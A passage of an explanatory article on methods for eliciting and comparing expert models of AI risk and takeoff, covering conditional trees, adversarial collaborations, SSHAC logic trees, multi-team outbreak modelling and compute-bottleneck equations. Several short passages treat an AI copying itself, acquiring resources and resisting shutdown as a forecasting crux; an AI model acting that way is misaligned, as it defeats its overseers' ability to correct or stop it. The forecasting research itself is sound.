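2. The expert thinks of events that could happen by an early date, typically 2030, that are at least 10 per cent likely and would raise this probability a lot.
3. The expert picks the best of them, makes it more concrete and says how likely extinction would be if it happened.
4. The interviewer repeats steps 2 and 3 for two later dates, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

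Question writers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction very unlikely, spent about a minute on each. The institute then drew up a shortlist. The same eight spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI each answered three or six of them, chosen at random. McCaslin and colleagues scored every question by the share of a person's entropy it would remove. In Ana's case, that share was 11 per cent. They chose a share because someone who puts extinction at 0.1 per cent has little entropy to lose, so every question would look useless if the reduction were measured in bits.

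The superforecasters found the questions from the interviews more informative than popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The difference was ninefold for questions that resolve by 2030 (p = 0.025) and elevenfold for later ones, though only the first was statistically significant. A large difference is unsurprising because the platforms had not tried to write informative questions.

The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It removed an average of 3.6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty (measured as entropy), but most of that came from one person, who gave the event a chance of only 0.5 per cent and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The question removed a quarter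 of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about half a per cent for the other seven. No difference between two questions on the shortlist was statistically significant.

Even so, some of the answers suggest that the two groups may have different models. Learning whether machines reach parity with humans before 2040 would reduce the experts' uncertainty by 4.2 per cent and the superforecasters' by 0.14 per cent. If that is right, a better timeline model would change the experts' estimates of risk but have almost no effect on the superforecasters'. However, only four experts answered this question.

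Another question asked whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070. A "yes" raised the experts' probability of extinction by half on average but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it to mean there would probably be no artificial general intelligence at all. The answer therefore served as evidence about the world, not as a cause. The study did not restrict its trees to causes, so their links need the same checking as the arrows in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks network.

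### The "Roots of Disagreement" collaboration

The institute also brought people with opposing views together to look for cruxes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

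Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute narrowed about 250 ideas for cruxes to 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

The two sides barely converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to something outside the project, the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the sides still disagreed, because each could list the other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later presented the collaboration in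 *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

In science, too, working with an opponent does not reliably change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of scholars who had done so reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated.

The crux expected to narrow the groups' disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts that assumed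 several answers at once, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement all the cruxes together would explain.

This is partly because a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of it ever rising above 1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent forecast already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Also, 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100, and there may be better cruxes that nobody thought of.

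The answers to the longer-term questions reveal more about the participants' models. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. A timeline model that stopped at the first milestone would leave out most of their disagreement. METR's pilot survey found a similar split over consequences.

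### Limits of conditional answers

A tree shows which events matter to an expert but not the functional form of the expert's model. Ana's three numbers fit a model in which automated research speeds up growth gradually, but they fit equally well one in which it has no effect until it reaches a threshold and then speeds up growth sharply. The analyst can narrow this down by varying the condition, for example by asking how fast AI would progress if AI did 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the research. Under Amdahl's law the answers are 2, 10 and 100 times today's pace. An expert who says 1.5, 3 and 4 has some other limit in mind, and the analyst should ask what it is.

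A crux can also be informative without belonging in any model. For both groups in the "Roots of Disagreement" study, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably seen new evidence, but their opinions don't make AI more or less dangerous. An analyst who turned the highest-scoring cruxes into variables would therefore include other experts' views in the model.

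Participants may interpret the same condition differently, in which case their probabilities are conditional on different events. For example, if the condition is that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters' first answers often broke the laws of probability. For example, a forecaster might put U at 1 per cent, a crux at 20 per cent, and U at 10 per cent if the crux happens. The last two answers imply a probability of at least 2 per cent for U, which contradicts the first. The survey software detected such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

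A subtler error can pass this check. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for P(U), P(O) and P(U if O), and calculated P(U if not O) from these. Ana's original answers of 10, 40 and 25 per cent would give

P(U if not O) = (0.10 − 0.40 × 0.25) / 0.60 = 0

Without the extra question, the expert would appear to believe that explosive growth is impossible unless AI automates AI research, which would be a strong claim about structure. When asked directly, she put the chance of explosive growth without that automation at 5 per cent. Omitting the question would also put the mutual information calculated from her answers at 0.14 bits, more than twice the correct figure. The question takes a minute and seems well worth asking.

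Asking about combinations of answers takes much longer, because each additional question doubles the number of combinations. Four questions have 16 combinations, and ten would have 1,024. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study judged all 16 combinations for four questions. On average, they thought extinction was 10.7 times as likely as their current estimate if all four warning signs appeared, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

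The format also suits some experts better than others. Interviewers sometimes could not get an expert to produce any yes-or-no events, and most of these experts were older professors. An analyst who wants rival model structures should be especially interested in them, because their models may consist of gradual processes that don't divide into events. An open interview or a causal map would probably work better for them.

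### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Specialists disagree about whether decomposition, or splitting a hard question into easier ones, makes forecasts more accurate. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies from between 1988 and 1996 that support it. A team that models the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks also reports that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and the team says it does not know whether the benefit remains when it combines the narrow answers into a total.

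A critic of that team argued that experts who know what an AI system can do would give better estimates if asked directly about the harm. For instance, the model treated its inputs as independent, but a very profitable attack would attract many imitators and defenders would respond. An expert asked directly about the harm can account for these effects without having to spell them out. The team replied that people asked a broad question may have different scenarios in mind without saying so, and that it already sees them interpret narrow questions differently.

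Older experiments suggest that both sides can be right. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that breaking an estimate into factors improved it when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made it worse otherwise. Their subjects, though, estimated quantities rather than conditional probabilities.

The way the answers are combined also affects how much an error in one of them changes the forecast. Ana's forecast is a weighted average of two cases, so if her 25 per cent is wrong by ten points, the total is wrong by only four. In a chain of necessary steps, the probabilities are multiplied, so errors in the same direction compound. If six steps each have a 90 per cent chance and a forecaster says 80 per cent for each, the product is 26 per cent when it should be 53. This is one way chains like Carlsmith's could give answers that are too low.

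The institute's own data are not enough to settle the matter. When the superforecasters worked through the 16 combinations, their average probability of extinction was 0.94 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in the main survey some months earlier. Two people accounted for the rise, and they may have learned something from the exercise or from the news in between. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth. The first tree questions resolve in 2030. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which are better for testing accuracy because the results come quickly.

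Decomposition may be worth doing even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of short-term questions whose answers give early signs of which imagined future is arriving. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) applies this to extinction risk in a public series that pairs the long-term question with four of the institute's indicators. An analyst who wants both accuracy and an explanation can ask for the direct forecast first, then for the parts, and keep both. The cyber-risk team would like to do the same and use the direct estimates to check its model, but has not had enough time with the experts.

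## Group procedures for producing several models

Interviews, causal maps and conditional questions usually draw out one expert's account at a time. To get several complete models, an analyst needs several people or teams to build them, and has to decide when they may see one another's work. If they talk first, they may settle on one person's idea before anyone has worked out an alternative, but without any discussion, nobody corrects their misunderstandings and they may answer slightly different questions. Epidemiologists, intelligence researchers and earthquake specialists have developed procedures that try to avoid both problems.

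### Why teams should start apart

Hoffman and Thiessen's comparison of thirteen separately built models of Chernobyl fallout shows one benefit of having groups work independently. The Ternirbu group's figures for 1989 were too low because it wrongly assumed tilled soil, but it also exaggerated how much contamination varied from person to person. As *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* points out, the two mistakes cancelled out for the most contaminated people, so that part of the prediction looked right. Somebody who had hired only Ternirbu and checked only those people would have trusted a model that contained a false assumption. Seeing another group's better prediction for the same year would at least have made them ask why the two models disagreed.

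If the groups had met before they started, one confident participant might have persuaded the rest that farmers would till the soil. All thirteen models would then have shared the mistake, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that the assumption was correct.

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, note that combined forecasts are worth more when the methods behind them are diverse, because their errors are then less correlated. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n models have errors of the same typical size s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of the models has an error of about

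s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 16 models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error to a quarter of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 73 per cent, slightly less of a reduction than two independent models would give, and adding more models cannot bring it below 71 per cent.

Competition alone does not keep modellers independent. Analysts at banks and brokers who value companies for investors build their models separately, but Burgman and colleagues point out that they can often see one another's final predictions and adjust their own towards the consensus. AI forecasters are in much the same position, because the best-known models are public and anyone who builds a new one already knows their forecast dates.

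### Modelling alone, together and alone again

Shea, Runge and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*, adapted the methods for eliciting numbers from individuals, such as the IDEA protocol, to whole modelling teams. They wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hundreds of groups were modelling the virus and posting results online within days. They thought this sharing was essential in a crisis, but worried that it would spread poor assumptions as fast as good ones and lead everyone to agree too soon. In their procedure a decision-maker, such as a public health agency, coordinates the teams:

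1. The decision-maker states the objective, lists the actions to compare, supplies common data and explains how to report uncertainty. Each team should give a full probability distribution, for example, and not just a best guess.
2. Each team works alone and projects what would happen under each action.
3. The decision-maker comments on each team's results and circulates everyone's results without names.
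4. The teams meet for a structured discussion of why their results differ, and share any information that some of them lacked.
5. Each team revises its model alone, using as much of the discussion as it thinks justified. Nobody asks for a consensus.
6. The decision-maker reports the new results, including the uncertainty within each model and the differences between models, and then combines them.

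The teams can also send the decision-maker back to step 1. An agency might ask how best to "control" a disease, for example, without saying whether it wants fewer cases or fewer deaths. These aims differ because a small outbreak in a nursing home may kill more people than a large one at a university. If a decision cannot wait, the agency can act on the results from step 2 and adjust later.

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, report a full trial with 16 teams and 17 models. The teams considered an imaginary American county of about 100,000 people that had closed its workplaces until 15 May 2020. They compared four options for non-essential workplaces: stay closed for six months, reopen at once, reopen two weeks after the peak in cases, or reopen once new cases fell to a small percentage of the peak. For each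 option they projected infections, deaths, peak hospital demand, the chance of another outbreak and the number of days closed. The first results were due on 15 June, the discussion was on 24 June, and the revised results were due on 12 July.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Days closed if workplaces never reopened | 184, 228 or 244, depending on the start date a team chose | 184 for every team |
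| Case level that triggers reopening | 1% of the peak | 5% of the peak |
| Meaning of "peak" | Not standardised | Highest seven-day average of reported cases |
| Teams that submitted results | 15 | 16 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for holding a discussion. Some teams had counted from the start of the forecast, others from the stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. Their answers differed by up to 60 days on a quantity that had only one correct value. The 1 per cent trigger was also a problem because cases never fell that far in several models, which made the option almost the same as staying closed.

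These changes improved the question more than the models. The teams' real disagreements remained after the discussion, as Shea and colleagues had intended. The models mostly ranked the options for public health in the same order, with staying closed the best and reopening at once the worst, but their estimates of infections and deaths differed greatly. A typical model showed less than half the uncertainty of the whole set. An agency that had relied on one team would probably have chosen the same option, but with far too much confidence about the outcome.

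The trial was less successful at explaining the disagreement. Each team completed a detailed checklist of its model's structure and assumptions, and Shea and colleagues searched the answers for features that predicted high or low results but found nothing obvious. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to trace differences between forecasts to particular structural choices, but unsurprising, because seventeen models that differ in dozens of ways offer few clean comparisons. An analyst would learn more by asking each team to switch one feature on and off in its own model.

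The researchers later compared the projections with reality. In 84 counties of similar size that kept stay-at-home orders in place, the median number of deaths over the six months was 48, and the middle half of the counties had between 27 and 71. The combined models had given a median of 73, with a middle half from 12 to 228. That is a respectable result for the summer of 2020, although such a wide interval was likely to contain the actual median. The comparison covers only one of the four options. The trial had no comparison group of teams that talked before they modelled, so it can't show how much starting independently helped.

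The median team spent 64 hours on the project and one spent 1,000, mostly without funding. The work helped lay the foundations for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which completed 13 rounds in just over a year. The usual advice is to consult between 5 and 20 individual experts, but Shea and colleagues do not know whether that range applies to models. In their data, it took fewer models to produce a reliable ranking than to estimate magnitudes reliably. A takeoff forecast mostly estimates magnitudes, such as the number of months between two milestones, so it may need more models.

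### Building a Bayesian network anonymously

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system for people who, unlike the epidemiologists, don't already know how to build models. It was developed with funding from IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Users build a Bayesian network, which is a causal map with probabilities attached. Each box in the map has a few possible states and a table that gives the probability of each state for every combination of its direct causes' states.

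One of the training problems concerns Sam, an Olympic swimmer who fails a drug test. One swimmer in a hundred takes banned drugs. The test is positive for 2 per cent of clean athletes and misses 5 per cent of those who take banned drugs. The first positive sample raises the probability that Sam cheated from 1 to 32 per cent, and the second raises it to 96 per cent. Then her doctor confirms that she takes a permitted medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49 per cent. Most people find such updates difficult, but the software calculates them correctly once somebody has entered the right variables and the links between them. If nobody had included the medicine, the probability would have stayed at 96 per cent, however carefully the group had estimated the other numbers.

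The work has six steps:

1. Study the problem and list the hypotheses and the evidence.
2. Choose the variables and their possible states.
3. Draw the arrows.
4. Fill in the probabilities.
5. Try the network on different scenarios.
6. Write a report.

At each step, participants must submit their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They then discuss the attempts in a forum and may go back to revise earlier work. Each participant keeps one pseudonym throughout, so others can follow that person's reasoning from step to step without knowing whether they are a professor or a student. A facilitator produces the group's version by combining several attempts or adopting one.

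The system is a relaxed form of the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Nicholson and colleagues also tried a strict version, in which everyone moved through the steps together and saw only the facilitator's summary. It took far too long because each of the six steps had several rounds. The relaxed version lets people see and copy one another's work, and Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back some of the biases Delphi was supposed to remove.

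Nicholson and colleagues summarise two experiments in which outside raters scored written reports without knowing which method had produced them. In one, 29 individuals used the system without its group features and scored substantially higher than 30 who had received general training in reasoning and used ordinary office software. The other lasted five weeks and tested groups of up to eight analysts with a facilitator. The groups scored significantly higher on all three problems than individuals who used the best available pen-and-paper methods. But the two conditions differed in both the tool and group work, and people in groups may do better with any tool. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not afford a third condition. Many participants also dropped out. In the groups, 145 of 198 people finished, compared with 23 of 44 in the control condition.

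The problems in these experiments had answers that followed from the information supplied. In the experiment with individuals, seven yes-or-no variables were enough to work out the answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the system helps people reason through a puzzle, but only weak evidence that it helps them find the right structure when nobody knows the answer, as with AI takeoff.

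The system would also need two changes before takeoff modellers could use it. First, it ends with a single network, so an analyst who wants alternative models would need to keep the participants' own networks from steps 3 and 4 as well as the facilitator's. Second, the arrows in a Bayesian network must not form a loop, which rules out the feedback between AI capability and algorithms. The usual fix is to give each factor a separate box for each year, with an arrow from AI capability in 2027 to algorithms in 2028, and so on, but five factors over six years would take thirty boxes.

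### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each carried out a large study of earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. The two studies gave very different results for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to resolve the problem, concluded in its 1997 report that the main difficulties came from procedure, especially how the studies had used experts, rather than from geology. The procedure it recommended gives each participant a role.

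*Proponents* argue for a particular model, for example of how quickly shaking weakens with distance from a fault. *Resource experts* present data they know well, without taking sides. *Evaluators* question both groups and judge how well the evidence supports each model. *Integrators* turn these judgements into a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a weighted alternative model or value. A panel of peer reviewers follows the work and objects if the others overlook a credible model. One person may hold several roles, but must make clear which one they are filling. A seismologist who has spent twenty years on a model can defend it openly as a proponent, but if she later becomes an evaluator, she must treat it like any other.

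The finished tree should cover the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, the centre is what the evidence most strongly supports, the body is the main spread of alternatives around it, and the range includes outlying models that a competent specialist could still defend. Six slight variants of the favourite model might get the centre right but would miss the range. In the 1997 report, the target was the views that the informed technical community would hold. The American nuclear regulator's 2012 guidance replaced this with defensible interpretations, which makes it clearer that the integrators are not conducting a poll.

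There are four levels of study:

| Level | Who builds the tree | How they learn about rival models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | From publications and their own knowledge |
| 2 | A small team | They also contact proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | A larger team, with reviewers present throughout | Formal workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators or teams, each with a separate tree, and a facilitator who combines them | Formal workshops |

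A Level 3 study normally has at least three workshops. At the first, the participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, they hear the proponents challenge one another, and at the third, they criticise a draft of the tree. The upper levels usually take years and make sense mainly for sites such as nuclear plants, where a mistake would have very serious consequences. Only Level 4 resembles the epidemiologists' approach, because several evaluators each complete their own tree. At the other levels, independence depends on whether one team treats other people's models fairly.

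A small tree for AI takeoff can reuse the invented capability index whose growth rate starts at 1 per year. Suppose the evaluators leave three questions open. Does progress feed back into research continuously or only every six months, when a new system is ready? Does growth follow a power law or the A log A form? If it follows a power law, is the exponent 1.2 or 1.5? The integrators give continuous feedback a weight of 0.3, the power law 0.8 and each exponent 0.5. These weights are invented, and how to interpret them is a separate question. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

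| Feedback | Functional form | Exponent | Weight of path | Index passes 1,000 times its start | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Power law | 1.2 | 0.12 | After 3.7 years | Yes |
| Continuous | Power law | 1.5 | 0.12 | After 1.9 years | Yes |
| Continuous | A log A | None | 0.06 | After 2.1 years | No |
| Half-year steps | Power law | 1.2 | 0.28 | By year 6 | No |
| Half-year steps | Power law | 1.5 | 0.28 | By year 4 | No |
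| Half-year steps | A log A | None | 0.14 | By year 4 | No |

Each row is a complete, runnable model. The tree is lopsided because the question about the exponent arises only for a power law. Ordinary input sampling on the continuous power law would vary only the exponent, so it would cover the first two rows and miss the other four, which carry 76 per cent of the weight. Stepwise feedback delays the thousandfold mark by about two years whatever the other assumptions. The functional form affects whether growth is singular, but only if feedback is continuous. The evaluators should therefore spend most of their time gathering evidence on how long it takes to build and test a new AI system.

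The evaluators also use their judgement to avoid overweighting similar models in the tree. Most takeoff models derive from the same growth equation, so an integrator who gave every published model its own equal branch would count that equation several times. Under SSHAC rules, the evaluators can put closely related models on one branch and split it further down, where the models differ.

### Merging causal maps

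Some groups want to end with a single diagram rather than a tree or a set. Burgman and colleagues distinguish two ways to get one. Participants can draw a map together and argue until they agree, or draw separate maps that an analyst merges mathematically.

A workshop on forest fires in south-eastern Australia combined elements of both. Cawson and colleagues divided 21 fire experts into groups, each with a mix of experience. The groups first listed the factors that determine whether wet eucalypt forest burns and how intensely. With a facilitator, they then ranked the factors, discussed their differences and drew conceptual models. One group built its model around moisture and another around microclimate, the local conditions under the trees. The experts largely agreed on the importance of drought, weather, topography and the dryness of dead leaves and twigs, but not on heatwaves, living plants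 or how the factors affect one another. Cawson and colleagues attributed the differences partly to the experts' backgrounds, which had determined what data they had collected and seen.

The workshop produced 13 models. To show what they had in common, Cawson and colleagues reduced their contents to a few broad themes and drew a consensus diagram, with thicker arrows for links that appeared more often. The diagram connected every pair of themes except climate and fire, and even those are arguably linked indirectly through weather. Little evidence could contradict a diagram with so few arrows missing. It is a reasonable summary of what the experts mentioned, but it explains little about fire. Cawson and colleagues thought the main benefit came from comparing the separate models, and they used the disagreements to decide what to study next.

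An example shows how merging experts' maps can go wrong in AI forecasting. Three hypothetical experts draw maps with the same five factors. The analyst records a 1 for each arrow an expert draws and a 0 for each arrow the expert omits, then adds up the results.

| Arrow | Dana | Emil | Farah | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips → experiments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiments → algorithms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
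| Algorithms → AI capability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chips → AI capability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI capability → algorithms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI capability → investment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment → chips | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Emil's map contains a feedback loop through algorithms, and Farah's contains one through investment. If the analyst keeps only the arrows that at least two experts drew, two arrows remain and both loops disappear. The merged map is a simple trend model, although two of the three experts believe that AI progress drives further AI progress. If the analyst keeps every arrow, the map gains a loop that nobody drew, from capability through investment, chips, experiments and algorithms back to capability. That loop may well be real, but an analyst should ask the experts about it before calling it their view.

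The totals don't measure the strength of an effect either. Two votes for an arrow mean that two people thought of it, perhaps because it is obvious. Standardising the names of the factors can also erase a disagreement, for example if an analyst filed the "moisture" and "microclimate" models under "weather".

Merged maps are useful as checklists, but the three maps should remain separate models for forecasting. If Dana sees the seven arrows in the merged map, she may decide she forgot about investment and add it to her own map in a second round.

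### Running such a procedure for AI takeoff

No AI forecasting group appears to have put independent teams through a procedure of this kind to build rival timeline or takeoff models. The AI Futures Project comes closest to a SSHAC Level 2 study, because it has reviewed earlier models and corrected its own after outside criticism. But it produces one set of equations, and its members only put different numbers into them. The "Roots of Disagreement" project had the participants, time and structured debate for such a procedure, but it produced forecasts rather than models. The workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified four rival pictures of automated research but did not turn them into equations.

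A takeoff study would need to start with a quantity that every model can produce. Existing models give incompatible outputs, such as a date, a number of years of progress compressed into one, or a condition for acceleration. One workable choice might be the number of months between the day an AI company could replace its human programmers with AI and the day AI does all of the company's research at least as well as the best humans. The organisers would need to define both days carefully, for example by specifying whether the count starts when AI could replace the programmers or when the company actually lets it. A similar ambiguity in the COVID-19 trial made a difference of 60 days, and some simulated takeoffs last only a few months.

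The teams would also need common scenarios in place of the four reopening options. The supply of chips could stay fixed or double every year, in each case with and without a six-month pause for safety testing. Forecasts should differ little between fixed and doubling supply in a model where clever AI makes up for scarce chips, but differ a lot in a model where experiments limit progress. The common data could include time horizons, spending on computing power and the growth of research staff. It should probably exclude estimates such as Davidson and Houlden's r, because they make sense only within one family of equations.

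Finding independent teams would be the hardest part, because the few people who build these models know one another's work. The organisers could recruit some teams from economics, epidemiology or engineering and ask them not to read existing AI forecasts before submitting a first version. Those teams would make some naive mistakes, which the discussion could correct. They would also need more time than the epidemiologists, many of whom could adapt a model they already had.

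The SSHAC roles suit discussion in this field well. Davidson could act as proponent for the view that software alone can drive an explosion, Ord for the view that the time needed to build each system prevents singular growth, and somebody from a chip company for hardware limits. The evaluators should be people without a well-known model of their own, which excludes many of the most knowledgeable candidates. Anonymous results would help too, but experts in such a small field might recognise one another's equations, so a facilitator could circulate the graphs first and reveal the equations later.

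In the second round, each team would revise its own model, and the organisers would publish both versions with the code. Comparing the versions would show whether the discussion removed mistakes or merely made the models more alike. If a team drops a feedback loop, for example, it should say what evidence persuaded it. A small first study could have four or five teams, one question and two rounds. The COVID-19 teams took about six weeks from the call for participants to the revised results.

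Takeoff happens at most once, so forecasts of it can't be checked against many cases, as forecasts for 84 counties can. The organisers can partly make up for this by also using every model to forecast quantities that can be measured sooner, such as next year's growth in time horizon or the share of research tasks that AI companies have automated. Models that share a parameter value today but differ in structure should start to give different predictions for some of these quantities within a few years.

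## Turning experts' accounts into equations

Even when a team has agreed on an account of takeoff, or an analyst has notes from expert interviews, somebody still has to write the account as equations before there is a model to run. It is easy to lose the expert's meaning in the process. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* calls the need for tools at this step urgent. Its main advice is to iterate. The analyst shows the experts what their beliefs imply, and then either the equations or the beliefs may change.

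Suppose an expert makes the uncontroversial claim that experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Two equations that both fit this claim can give answers that differ by a factor of 500.

### From a sentence to a program

Each variable in an expert's account needs a defined unit. "Researchers" could mean people on the payroll or hours of work adjusted for skill, and the unit has to cover AI researchers too. "Computing power" could mean operations per year or the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest models. An equation that adds hours to operations is wrong whatever the expert believes, because its units don't match. The simplest remedy is to divide every quantity by its present value, so that research labour L, computing power C and research output R all start at 1.

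The expert is describing a relationship that holds at each moment, in which this year's researchers and chips produce this year's research. Software, by contrast, accumulates from year to year. Cunningham and colleagues draw plain arrows for the first kind of link and triangles for accumulation, so each diagram corresponds to exactly one system of equations. An ordinary causal map uses the same arrow for both, so the analyst has to ask which one the expert means.

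*Functional form.* Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal shares it is

R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, the company needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If σ is large, extra researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but its limit there is R = √(L · C), the Cobb-Douglas form. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C).

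The analyst now runs the equation under extreme conditions. Computing power stays at today's level in every row of this table except the last.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.00 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no limit | no limit |
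| Today's, but no chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row rules out σ = 2, because a quarter of the research would continue without any chips, and the expert said that experiments *need* them. The other three columns all fit her statement and give nearly the same output when the research staff doubles, which is the largest change most research managers have ever seen in a year. But with a million times the labour, output rises 1,000-fold if σ is 1 and never more than doubles if σ is 0.5.

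Few AI researchers have an opinion about σ, so the analyst should ask about a consequence they can picture, such as "If your chips stayed the same and you could have as many excellent researchers as you liked, is there a speed that research could never exceed?" With equal shares, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's speed, so an answer of "about twice today's speed" means that σ is 0.5, "about 16 times" means 0.8, and "no limit" means at least 1. To check the shape of the curve, the analyst can then ask how fast research would go with the same chips and a hundred times the labour. Someone whose ceiling is 16 should say about five times as fast. If she says 15 times, her answers don't fit this kind of curve, and the analyst needs another.

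Asking about scarce chips instead of abundant labour works much less well. *AI 2027* asked researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the computing power, and Davidson and Houlden report that the answer was about 40 per cent. No value of σ makes the slowdown that small with equal shares, so the answer rules out equal shares, but it doesn't determine σ. An analyst could match it with σ = 1 and a share of 0.22 for computing power, or with σ = 0.5 and a share of 0.07. Unlimited labour would bring unlimited output in the first case and at most a 13.5-fold increase in the second.

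*Revision.* After seeing the table, the expert may decide that there is a ceiling after all. She may also object that better researchers would learn the same things from smaller experiments, in which case the analyst has to go back to the first step and change how the model measures computing power. The analyst should keep each version and the reason for the change, so that people can later tell whether a ceiling came from the expert or from the person writing the code.

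### Evidence on the computing bottleneck

Many modellers assume a value for σ. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1. Duplicated work reduces their 900-fold rise in research labour to about 231-fold, which the formula with equal shares converts into their 15-fold speed-up. With the same labour, software progress would be about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.9 and only twice as fast at σ = 0.5. Their simulation does include slow starts, since the range they sample for this speed-up begins at twofold. But at σ = 0.5, adding more labour beyond that point would bring almost no further benefit, whereas in their equations more AI labour continues to help.

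*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses the Cobb-Douglas form, for technology in general. It sets labour's share at 0.7 because about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development goes on labour. A million-fold rise in labour would then multiply research effort by about 16,000. Spending shares are reasonable evidence of how much slightly more labour would help today, but they don't show whether σ is 1.

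Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more of it per employee, and it will shift further the more easily one replaces the other. In their model

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. They had 27 data points, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

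The slope, σ, was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing power are used in fixed proportions. The results differ because the price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier grew so large that each one became more expensive. The choice of unit in the first step of the translation therefore reversed the conclusion.

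Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing in every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The two sources may define "training" differently, but the difference between a third and nine times is very large.

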